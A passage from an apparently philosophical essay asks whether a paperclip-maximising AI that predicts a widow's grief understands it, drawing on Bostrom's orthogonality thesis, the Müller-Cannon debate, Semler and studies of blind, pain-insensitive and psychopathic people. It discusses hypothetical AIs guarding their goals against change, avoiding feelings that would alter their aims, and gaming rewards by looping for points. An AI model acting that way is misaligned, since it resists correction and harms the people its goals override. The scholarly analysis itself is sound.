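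Daniel Dennett objected that simulation might just be a form of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and asks himself what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on how much physics he knows. The encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory* reports the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reply that a simulator can do without a theory if it runs on the same kind of process as its target. Two chess players meet this condition, unlike Dennett and the bridge.

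The maximiser is in Dennett's position, because it has no grief of its own to reuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar character, a "Super-Reasoner" named Rosanna. When Lisa looks at a yellow banana, a friend pictures a yellow banana by reusing his own visual system. Rosanna produces the same picture by calculating from her detailed knowledge of how vision works. On definitions of simulation that require reuse, only the friend simulates Lisa's experience.

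Strictly applied, such a definition would exclude the maximiser even if it built a working copy of human grief. "Reuse" means making a mechanism do something other than its main job, and predicting the family would be this copy's main job. That seems a poor reason to deny that the maximiser understands them. Supporters of the second position could drop the reuse requirement and ask only for a state that resembles grief, but then they would have to include Rosanna, who did everything by theory.

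The best evidence for simulation comes from how people recognise emotions in faces. *Simulation Theory* reports that patients whose brain damage has impaired their experience of fear, disgust or anger also have trouble recognising that same emotion in other people's faces, but still understand it conceptually. A man who can't recognise a frightened face may still be able to explain why a fire alarm frightens people. Understanding fear therefore includes at least two abilities, and only the ability to recognise it in faces seems to depend on feeling it. The maximiser, working from the family's letters and accounts, might need only the conceptual understanding.

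Simulation also fails in predictable ways. People who are given a coffee mug demand more money to sell it than they predicted they would before they owned it. One explanation is that they imagined owning the mug while still in a non-owner's state of mind. If so, a friend of the widow may misjudge her because he is cheerful when he simulates her state of mind.

### When a model might contain a mind

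An optimiser with enough computing power could predict the widow by running a detailed copy of her. In the 2013 discussion, Kawoomba worried that such a copy might itself suffer. One participant replied, with an example from mathematics, that a predictor can often get the same answer from something much simpler.

We can write 4 as 2², replace each 2 with a 3 to get 3³ = 27, and subtract 1 to get 26. We can then write 26 in powers of 3, replace each 3 with a 4, and subtract 1 again to get 41. The numbers keep growing for an extremely long time, but the mathematician Reuben Goodstein proved that every sequence of this kind ends at 0. Starting from 4, the number of steps has more than 120 million digits. A program that worked through them all would eventually print 0, but a program that printed 0 immediately would give the same output without containing anything that corresponds to the steps.

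An undertaker may know which coffin a family will choose without imagining their feelings. In the same way, the maximiser might predict that the widow will refuse an early offer without running any process that itself grieves. But how much a model can leave out depends on the question. Predicting whether the widow will sell takes much less detail than predicting the exact words she will use when she finds the sign gone. Nobody knows how detailed a model has to be before it feels anything, or whether a computer model could feel anything at all.

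The maximiser would have no reason to care about simulated people. A designer who did care would want what the participants called a nonperson predicate, a test that certifies a model as too simple to be a person. The maximiser would choose simple models when they freed computing power for other uses, but it would run a thousand grieving copies of the widow if that led to even one more paperclip.

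A sandbox would keep their grief from interfering with the maximiser's plans by restricting what leaves the simulation. The part that chooses actions receives only the message "70% likely to accept", so the copy's longing to keep the sign can't affect what the maximiser does. Human beings are worse at containing the emotions they simulate. Someone who imagines a friend's funeral may end up in tears, and *Simulation Theory* cites research in which people automatically imitated the faces they saw and felt some of the emotion as a result. An engineer doesn't need to build this effect into an artificial agent.

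Pearce could say that when a maximiser runs a copy of a grieving widow, the copy grieves and the maximiser doesn't. If that is right, the maximiser could run the copy and still lack what the acquaintance account requires.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so he thinks almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. He allows for some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

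The thesis is easy to accept for anyone who shares David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate without a desire. But Bostrom thinks it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. Suppose that believing the widow's wishes matter gives any agent some motive to respect them. The maximiser could still have a stronger desire for paperclips. Or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring that belief. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire, yet it still finds excellent plans for making paperclips.

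Bostrom also chose the word "intelligence" to avoid an argument about rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because such a man could still be brilliant at planning. Pearce argues that an ideally rational agent would give weight to everyone's preferences. If he is right, the maximiser is irrational in his sense, but it can still get the factory, so Bostrom's thesis is unaffected.

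Bostrom says the same about moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them. An agent could lack whatever faculty full understanding requires and still be very good at prediction and planning. The fourth position and the orthogonality thesis can therefore both be true.

### Whether it could think better of its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear a superintelligence rely on two different ideas of intelligence. An agent that could outwit humanity would need general intelligence, including the ability to step back from a task and see it in a wider setting. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. But the agent in the orthogonality thesis seems to have only instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a goal without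 questioning the goal.

Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Believers in the danger expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this line is arbitrary. By their reasoning, if the maximiser can work out why the sign matters to the widow, it could also ask whether the sign matters more than the steel.

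The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could consider adopting a different goal. But it would need some standard for comparing the two goals, and while it is deciding, its only standard is the number of paperclips. Keeping its present goal will nearly always lead to more of them.

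One exception is an example of Häggström's in which a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the maximiser. It offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser calculates that it should accept, and rewrites its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) develops counterexamples that depend on the agent's surroundings, but treats them as refuting only a strong version of the thesis, on which almost every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment. A weak version, on which each pairing is possible in some environment, survives. The captured maximiser also changed its goal because of a bribe and a threat, not because it saw that ecosystems matter.

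Häggström's reply assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, and he admits that this makes the reply partly circular. It would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true, but doesn't rule it out.

Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks that even this combination would be less reassuring than it sounds. He cites a survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards objective moral truths and 41% towards the view that moral judgements motivate. A familiar problem case for the latter view is a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics but has no inclination to behave well. The view's strictest defenders accept that such a professor could exist but deny that he is making genuine moral judgements.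 They would also have to accept that a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and deny only that it was making a genuine moral judgement.

Other critics think good values and high intelligence are likely to develop together, even if one could exist without the other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is value-laden from the start. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect values of some kind in anything that evolved, though organisms with different needs may have different values. Dung points out that programmers who train a system by reinforcement choose the reward, and can train large, sophisticated models to pursue something as trivial as a video game score. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect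 points by going round in circles. He leaves open whether this method could produce every ability a superintelligence needs, whatever the reward.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that language models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, so we should not assume that a superintelligence would have a primitive grasp of morality. This weakens the fear that a machine would harm people because it misunderstood them. But the maximiser had to understand the family's values well to write its letter, and this understanding did not prevent the loss of the sign.

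### Pearce's concession

Pearce had conceded that a "narrow" superintelligence could turn people into paperclips without any insight. In the comments that HedWeb collects, he wonders whether such a system deserves to be called superintelligent or is "just polymorphic malware". But malware can do a lot of damage, and if Pearce is right, the maximiser still melts the sign, though out of ignorance.

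So the fourth position offers protection only if the agent becomes acquainted with suffering. Pearce thought an unconscious optimiser might discover consciousness by accident, and that the discovery would be momentous enough to change its goals. He also granted that a maximiser might have no motive to look for it, just as a heroin addict may have no motive to learn about anything except his next supply.

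The maximiser might even have a motive to avoid feeling human grief. Bostrom argues that agents generally have reason to prevent changes to their final goals, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. If reading Pearce convinced the maximiser that feeling grief would make it care about the family, it could predict that it would then make fewer paperclips, so it would avoid the feeling. People who refuse to try heroin because they have heard how good it is use much the same reasoning. Stronger evidence for the fourth position would give a well-informed maximiser more reason to avoid feeling grief.

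Even an agent that came to care about suffering might not care about the sign. If the widow had moved to Portugal and never heard that the sign was gone, the broken promise would wrong her without making her suffer, as the lies of Ben's friends might wrong him.

Pearce went further and said that even a superintelligence with full insight into human experience might convert people into "utilitronium", matter arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. Häggström notes that Bostrom had discussed a similar outcome and had suggested reserving the Milky Way for humans while converting the rest of the accessible universe. The widow might prefer her grief to that kind of bliss, and an agent that knew exactly how both grief and bliss felt to her could still give her the bliss.

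### Moral concepts without consciousness

The maximiser lacks both feelings and concern for others. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Jen Semler (2025) argues that an agent could lack feelings and still be moral. She imagines engineers who cannot make a robot conscious but set out to build one that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does.

Pain looks like the hardest concept to give the robot. Semler concedes that the robot wouldn't have the whole concept, since it wouldn't know how pain feels. But she thinks nobody has the whole of any concept, and that we already use a third-person concept when we think about other people's pain. The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

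The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that gives her the frequency of the light from everything she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw about colours, but he thinks she can't grasp why certain colours calm people or cheer them up. Semler answers that the woman could learn that blue is calming and study what happens in the brain. She might even guess that red suggests anger, because people associate it with blood and fire.

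Semler judges moral understanding by a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities obviously requires feelings, so the maximiser might well have them. It could explain why melting the sign wrongs the widow, and infer that selling the father's desk would wrong the daughter.

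Semler also argues that people often understand the moral importance of experiences they can't imagine. They can see that hurting an octopus is wrong even if they don't know what pain is like for an octopus. The philosopher Carissa Véliz would reply that they have at least felt some pain, and that this is what lets them see why any pain matters. Semler admits that the people in her examples are all conscious and that her claim about an agent with no experience is partly speculative. But she thinks her opponents need to explain what a little experience adds.

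Her other example, the philosophical zombie, is less helpful. A zombie is an imaginary being that functions exactly like a person but has no experiences, so by definition it uses moral concepts as well as people do. But it also has a working counterpart of every human mechanism, including whatever makes people scream when they touch a hot stove, so the example doesn't show that an agent could learn the same concepts from descriptions alone.

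Semler's robot would differ from the maximiser mainly in what it wants. She distinguishes cognitive empathy (representing what others feel) from affective empathy (feeling it with them). The robot would have only the first, but it could also want other people to do well, though something other than feeling would have to supply that desire. If she is right, engineers who want the sign to stay up should work on what the machine wants and don't need to make it grieve. Someone who holds the fourth position might tell them to make it conscious first.

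### Whether the dispute is about a word

The remark that the two sides disagreed only about what to call understanding is partly true. When a participant called Shminux brought up psychopaths, Pearce agreed that a psychopath can often predict people better than they can predict themselves, and knows that his victims suffer. Nobody on the other side had claimed that the maximiser would feel anything. So both sides could agree about what the maximiser can predict and what it will do if it never feels anything.

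Pearce answered that he did mean something different by the word, but that it referred to something real. In his comments on HedWeb, he says that someone could have all the third-person facts about bats and be "none the wiser" about what it is like to be one. He added that a person can want to know this without believing in objective moral truths, and that some people even want to know kinds of experience that evolution has never used to carry information. Such knowledge might not improve any predictions, so wanting it can't be the same as wanting better predictions.

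If both sides stopped using "understand" and talked only about predicting a state, feeling it, and holding a value, some of the dispute would disappear. They could say that the maximiser predicts the widow's grief but doesn't feel it, without deciding whether that counts as understanding her. But they would still disagree about which minds are possible. Pearce thought that not even a psychopath could wantonly harm someone whose perspective he represented as his own, and Yudkowsky thought that an engineer could build a mind that would.

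The dispute would again be merely verbal if Pearce counted an agent as having felt the widow's grief only when it left her sign alone. He would then be right by definition, as are the strictest defenders of the view that moral judgements motivate when they discuss Dung's professor. To avoid this, he needs some other evidence that an agent has felt grief, such as a pattern of brain activity or a type of mistake that only people without the experience make.

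## Studies of people judging experiences they have never had

If people learn something from experience that they can't learn from descriptions, those who lack the experience should make mistakes that others avoid. Researchers have looked for such mistakes in people born blind and in people born unable to feel pain. They have also tested how well people predict their own feelings and guess one another's opinions.

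### Colour and appearance in people born blind

Blind people understand colour better than John Locke expected. He thought that a blind man who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean their texture. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who already knew that colours belong to physical things and that people perceive them only with their eyes.

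Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles once by similarity of shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated how often each group had put the two in the same pile, then measured the correlation between the groups' figures. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs identically, and 0 would mean no relation between the rankings.

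| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average sighted person with sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average blind person with sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| How easily sighted people put it into words | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The last row shows how briefly and consistently sighted people described their piles. Colour was by far the easiest to describe. "White" was enough for polar bears, sheep and swans, whereas people described shapes at length and in different ways. Blind people did worst on colour, though they should have done best on it if they learned about animals' looks mainly by remembering what sighted people told them. Kim and colleagues think blind people mostly infer an animal's looks from what kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers,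 but not that it has a red breast.

The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. When the researchers asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape from the other two, 65% of the sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of the blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Inference also led most of them to answer correctly that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily. Most sighted participants said that sharks have skin.

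People without sight make characteristic mistakes, but a single sentence, such as "hippos are bald", could correct most of them. The study measured what descriptions had taught these twenty people, which may be much less than descriptions could teach. Blind participants also rated animals as less familiar and sorted them differently by diet. The correlation between the two groups for diet was 0.78, about the same as for skin texture. Some of the disagreement about looks may therefore reflect a general lack of contact with animals.

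Locke had another explanation that would fit the results. Blind people know shapes by touch, so a description of a shape can remind them of something they have felt. They have no such experience of colour, so "polar bears are white" gives them only a link between words. Kim and colleagues could not rule this out. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* gives Locke's explanation some support. In that study, blind people used gestures to act out animals and large objects less often than sighted people did, but there was no such difference for things they could pick up and use.

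Blind people seem to know more than isolated facts about colour, which makes Locke's explanation less convincing. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, tested whether blind people also understand why things have the colours they do. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, explains that only half of the 20 blind participants said bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the 19 sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and were less sure about two books.

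The researchers then asked everyone to imagine an island whose inhabitants used unfamiliar objects, such as green gems that supply power. Participants guessed whether the next object of each type would be the same colour as the first. Nobody had ever seen these objects, and the blind and sighted groups again gave similar answers. Their explanations were similar too. About half of each group said that objects such as stop signs get their colours from convention, and about a quarter said that the colour makes them easier to see.

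On Wilkenfeld's account, this counts as understanding because the participants could adapt what they knew to a new case. A blind person might even understand the colour of bananas in this sense without knowing they are yellow. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, drew a similar conclusion in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021). She said talking to people conveys an in-depth understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts, which is nearly the reverse of what Locke expected.

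In a later study from Bedny's group, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Both groups gave higher estimates for the objects that benefit from being colourful. A typical blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for a typical sighted person's.

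One sighted participant explained that the fairy tale books at home were colourful. A blind participant said that such books are for children, and colours grab children's attention. The blind participant gave the better explanation despite having weaker evidence. Sight still seems to have helped with the details. For the difference within each pair, agreement was 0.86 between two groups of sighted people but 0.51 between blind and sighted people.

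People can also know an object's colour without using it to classify the object. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes earlier work by Connolly and colleagues, in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting the same foods into groups. Bourget might compare them to his smoker, who knew the risk for years before that knowledge affected what she did. A simpler explanation is that colour is not much use to people who have to judge whether a tomato is ripe by touch.

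### Two forms of colour knowledge in the brain

Sighted people may store knowledge of colour in two ways. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Wang, Men and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of sighted people and of people blind from birth or early childhood. A region in the left dorsal anterior temporal lobe supported knowledge of objects' colours in both groups. Other regions supported this knowledge only in sighted people.

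This looks like a physical record of what Mary gains when she leaves her black-and-white room. She would have had the first form of knowledge all along, and would acquire the second by seeing colors. In the Harvard Gazette's *Making sense of how the blind 'see' color* (2019), Alfonso Caramazza, who worked on the study, says blind people acquire the first form of knowledge about red much as everyone learns about quarks or justice. Defenders of the acquaintance account can accept this but reply that blind people are missing how red looks, whereas quarks don't look like anything.

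*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes another experiment in which sighted and blind people judged the similarity of colours from their names alone. A colour area of the visual cortex tracked the similarities in sighted people, while a region associated with language tracked them in blind people. Both groups could do the task, so at least some judgements about colour don't depend on the visual area.

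A brain pattern of this sort does not appear for every visual experience, so its absence while someone thinks about an experience does not show that they never had it. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports a search for the pattern using the names of animals and words such as "flash" and "sparkle". The researchers found no evidence of perceptual coding even in sighted people, who have seen things sparkle. This limits the pattern's use as the independent evidence Pearce needs, which would show that someone has had an experience whatever they do afterwards.

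### People born unable to feel pain

In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied twelve people with congenital insensitivity to pain, the same condition as the hypothetical pain doctor described at the start. They tested how well these people could judge pain in others.

When the patients read or heard about painful situations, they rated the pain much as other people did. They were also about as likely as other people to see pain in a face. But when they watched video clips of people getting hurt in which no face or voice showed signs of pain, their ratings were lower and more variable than the comparison group's, and the clips upset them less.

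This is better evidence for the acquaintance account than the mistake about hippos. The patients knew from words how much an injury should hurt, but could not fully apply that knowledge to an injury they saw. The doctor might likewise judge pain well when a patient winces, but underestimate the pain of a man who holds out a badly burned hand without complaint. But the study did not test whether training would remove the difference. If the doctor had shown such burns to other people and recorded their ratings, she might have learned to judge the burns correctly.

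The study also had no correct answers to check the ratings against. It compared the patients' ratings with those of people who could feel pain, not with reports from the people in the clips. If those who could feel pain overestimated it in the clips, the patients' lower ratings might have been more accurate. That seems unlikely to explain the whole result, since the patients also disagreed more among themselves.

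Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, both for faces and for the clips. There was no such relation in the comparison group. People who have felt pain may recognise a painful injury whether or not they are especially empathetic, whereas someone who hasn't may have to make an effort to imagine what the injury means for the victim. The finding doesn't show that empathy caused the higher ratings, and with only twelve patients it is easy to overinterpret.

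*Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in physicians, summarises a later study in which Danziger and colleagues scanned patients' brains. Watching other people's pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex in both the patients and the comparison group. These areas also respond when people feel pain themselves. Among the patients, those with higher empathy scores had more activity in other areas near the middle of the brain, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

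According to *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, the insula and cingulate cortex may respond to anything that seems important, and the patients may have reached their judgements by thinking about the other person's point of view. If so, the same areas were active in both groups for different reasons, and the activity does not show that the patients were feeling something like pain on other people's behalf.

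That experiment approached the question from the other side, by using hypnosis to reduce the pain that people felt. As the title says, their brains then responded less to pain in others. This suggests that people who can feel pain do use their own pain system when they see someone hurt, even if people without one can manage by another route. (Hypnosis may also have made them less responsive in general, which would weaken that conclusion.)

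People with more experience of pain do not always respond more strongly to the pain of others. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* cites studies in which people with chronic pain showed less activity than usual in the brain's touch areas while they watched others in pain. The paper argues that effective empathy needs intact signals from the body, but acknowledges that other mechanisms might explain its own results.

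It is also unclear what people with congenital insensitivity to pain have missed. According to *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, they feel distress when they look at pictures of injured bodies. If pain consists of a sensation and a distress that usually comes with it, they may lack the sensation but know the distress quite well. Pearce, who cared mainly about the distress, could say that the patients judged pain as well as they did because they were acquainted with the part that matters.

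### Foreseeing one's own feelings

Most people have no experience of parenthood, blindness or life in a new country when they have to imagine it or make a decision about it. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that such cases raise a problem for rational choice. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she could not have learned without it, as seeing colour does for Mary. It is personally transformative if it also changes what she cares about.

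Having a child is Paul's main example of an experience that does both. To choose in the usual way, a woman would compare how good her life would be with a child and without one. Paul thinks how good her life would be with a child depends largely on what having the child would be like for her. She can't know this beforehand, so she can't make the comparison on that basis.

Daniel Gilbert and other psychologists have tested the related question of whether people need to imagine an event to predict how much they will enjoy it. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) reports two experiments with undergraduates. In one, 25 students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a man. They either had information about him, such as his profile and photograph, or knew only how much another student had enjoyed meeting him. In the other, 88 students predicted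 how they would feel about an evaluation from a peer.

In both experiments, the students predicted their own feelings more accurately from another student's reaction than from information about the event. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports an improvement of 30 to 60 percent. Students and independent judges had both expected the opposite. A grant report on Grantome, a database of research funding, reports the same finding in a Korean sample. The same project found that people expect a friend's report to be more useful than a stranger's, although the two were equally useful.

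People also misjudge how larger events would make them feel. Gilbert and his colleagues, quoted in *Time*, describe earlier research in which people overestimated how unhappy they would be after becoming disabled and how happy they would be after winning a prize. So someone who wants to know how satisfied she would be with life in a wheelchair should probably ask people who use one, even if she feels she can picture it perfectly well.

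The philosopher Elizabeth Harman answers Paul in much this way. She thinks a woman can learn from other people's testimony that having a child would be good for her, even if she can't learn what it would be like. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats the problem as ordinary uncertainty. The woman doesn't know what value the experience would have for her, but she can give each possible value a probability and calculate a weighted average, as the paperclip maximiser does with paperclips.

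Suppose that 70% of parents much like her rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and the other 30% at 3. The expected value is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. If she expects to rate her life without children at 6, having a child has the higher expected value. She can work this out without knowing how either life would feel.

Paul objects that statistics about parents may not tell a woman which group she would belong to. The same is true of most medical decisions, and patients still have reason to look at survival rates. Her objection about changing preferences is harder to answer. She imagines someone who could become a vampire. Every vampire he knows recommends it, but they all have vampires' tastes, and he may not want to become a person who enjoys drinking blood. Parents who rate their lives at 8 have parents' preferences too. The calculation requires a value for each outcome, but it doesn't determine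 whether that value should be based on the person's preferences before or after the change.

Paul also thinks that someone who leaves such a choice to other people's reports gives up part of what makes the choice her own. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like. This preserves the role of acquaintance, but it is a poor guide if that life might be horrible.

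Gilbert's experiments support Harman and Pettigrew on the forecasting question, within limits. The events were short, and the students had presumably met strangers and received criticism before. Researchers can't test parenthood the same way, because they can't assign people at random to have children. The method also works only because people react alike, since one student's report of a date would otherwise have been useless to another. And a rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't describe the experience, so Paul could accept every result and still say that the students did not know what the date would be like until they went on it.

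### Taking another person's perspective

People can also use imagination to work out what somebody else feels or thinks, and most expect it to help. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking*, described several tests of this ability to 336 people. In about two thirds of the answers, respondents predicted that participants who imagined themselves in the other person's position would do better than participants who received no special instructions.

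In the first 15 of the 25 experiments, participants tried to recognise emotions from faces, eyes or postures, to spot fake smiles, or to tell when someone was lying. Those who tried to take the other person's perspective were about a quarter of a standard deviation less accurate overall. In nine further experiments, people predicted what partners, friends or strangers would think of things like films, jokes and art. Perspective taking made them slightly less accurate on one measure and made no clear difference on two others. In one early experiment, the researchers also told some participants to consult their own feelings, which significantly reduced their accuracy.

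The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements, and a comparison group used any strategy they liked.

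The comparison group got an average of 4.9 answers exactly right, and the people who had imagined their partner's day got 3.95. Someone choosing numbers at random would get about three. People who had asked about all 20 statements got 8.6, and those who could ask about only half improved only on that half. Everyone was overconfident, and the people who had imagined their partner's day thought they had got more than 13 right.

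Unsurprisingly, people predicted a partner's answer better after hearing it in words, although they still had to guess the number. The more useful finding is that imagining the partner's life did not help, which challenges the view that understanding people means simulating them. A simulation theorist can reply that everyone simulates automatically, so the instruction to imagine added nothing useful. The comparison group was also free to use imagination. But if that reply is right, these experiments can't show that simulation helps either.

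Having a similar mind can still help, even without imagination. Eyal and colleagues mention an earlier study of married couples who would have predicted each other better by simply assuming that their partner agreed with them. A paperclip maximiser could not usefully make that assumption about people, but it could still ask them questions, which worked better than anything else in the last experiment.

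### Other experiences to draw on

Everyone in these studies had some experience to draw on. Locke wrote about a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* suggests that blind people may connect colours with other sensations in this way. If so, someone who has never seen red could partly understand it through her other senses, and a correct answer about red would not prove that she understood it from words alone.

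People seem to form some colour associations without sight. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. They may have learned this from how people talk, and seeing colours may strengthen it. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that colour-blind people connect colours with much the same emotions as everyone else, whether they see the colours or only read their names. This gives Semler some support against Rodogno, who doubted that a blind woman could grasp why certain colours calm people. But people with red-green colour blindness see some colours, so they are not in that woman's position.

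The people who couldn't feel pain had presumably been frightened, embarrassed and unhappy. Gilbert's students had enjoyed some conversations and disliked others, so they already knew what a good time was like when they heard that someone else had had one. An agent with no experiences would have nothing comparable to connect the words to. Studies of people can't show how well such an agent would judge experiences, because every volunteer has had some. Tests on language models are closer to that case, although nobody knows for certain that those models have no experiences.

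The tests also score only judgements. Defenders of the predictive account require only accurate judgement, so they can count each accurate answer in their favour, but defenders of the acquaintance account can accept all the same scores. If Mary sorted Kim's cards in her black-and-white room, she would put the polar bear with the swan and the flamingo with the pig, but the task would not test whether she knew what pink looks like.

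## Studies of people who know of suffering, or feel pain, without concern

Danziger's patients had never felt pain, but other people's injuries could upset them. Psychopathic offenders, by contrast, know from their own injuries what pain is like, yet many have hurt others without apparent regret. If they fully understand what their victims go through, then a human mind can understand suffering and remain unmoved, which Pearce denied.

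Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. In prisons, researchers usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which a clinician scores from an interview and official records. Outside prisons, they mostly use questionnaires. The traits come in degrees, so a "psychopath" in this research is usually someone who scores above a cut-off.

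### Moral and conventional rules

Children as young as three think that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that psychologists turned this into a test, in which a rule is conventional if some authority could suspend it and moral otherwise.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the test to ten psychopathic patients in British secure hospitals and ten other patients. The psychopathic patients did not distinguish between the two kinds of rule. They tended to say that breaking any rule, whether about dress or about hitting people, was unacceptable no matter who allowed it. They were also less likely to mention the victim's suffering when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair thought a lack of empathy was responsible. People who don't feel for victims may not see that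 suffering is a reason against an act, whatever the rules say.

That would fit Pearce's view, because it makes callousness a kind of ignorance. But a patient who hopes for release has a good reason to tell a psychologist that every act is morally wrong. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) removed this incentive by telling participants that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asking which ones. Among 109 imprisoned offenders, IQ and some components of psychopathy predicted how well people did, but the total psychopathy score did not. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

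The new test is limited too, because an offender could pass it by knowing which acts other people condemn. An atheist who went to a Catholic school can likewise sort sins into mortal and venial without believing in sin. So the result is good evidence that psychopathic offenders can represent ordinary moral values, but it doesn't show what they themselves think of those values.

### Moral dilemmas

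The claim that psychopaths understand morality and ignore it is best known from the title of a 2010 paper by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic centre and 35 men without convictions. Each man read 21 dilemmas. Seven involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

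Most people are more willing to flip the switch than to push the man, and a common explanation is that pushing somebody to his death feels much worse. If so, people with flat emotions should be more willing to push. A stressful task significantly raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol in the other groups but not in the psychopathic offenders, so by this physical measure the offenders did have flat emotions. But all three groups were more willing to cause impersonal harm than personal harm, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

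Fourteen people are too few to support the claim in the paper's title. The researchers also asked everyone how important it is to keep promises, not to steal and so on. The psychopathic offenders scored 276 on average and the men without convictions 286, a gap of about 0.23 standard deviations. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from the psychopathic offenders scoring roughly 0.4 standard deviations higher to their scoring roughly 0.85 lower. The data are therefore consistent with either a normal understanding of morality or a serious deficit.

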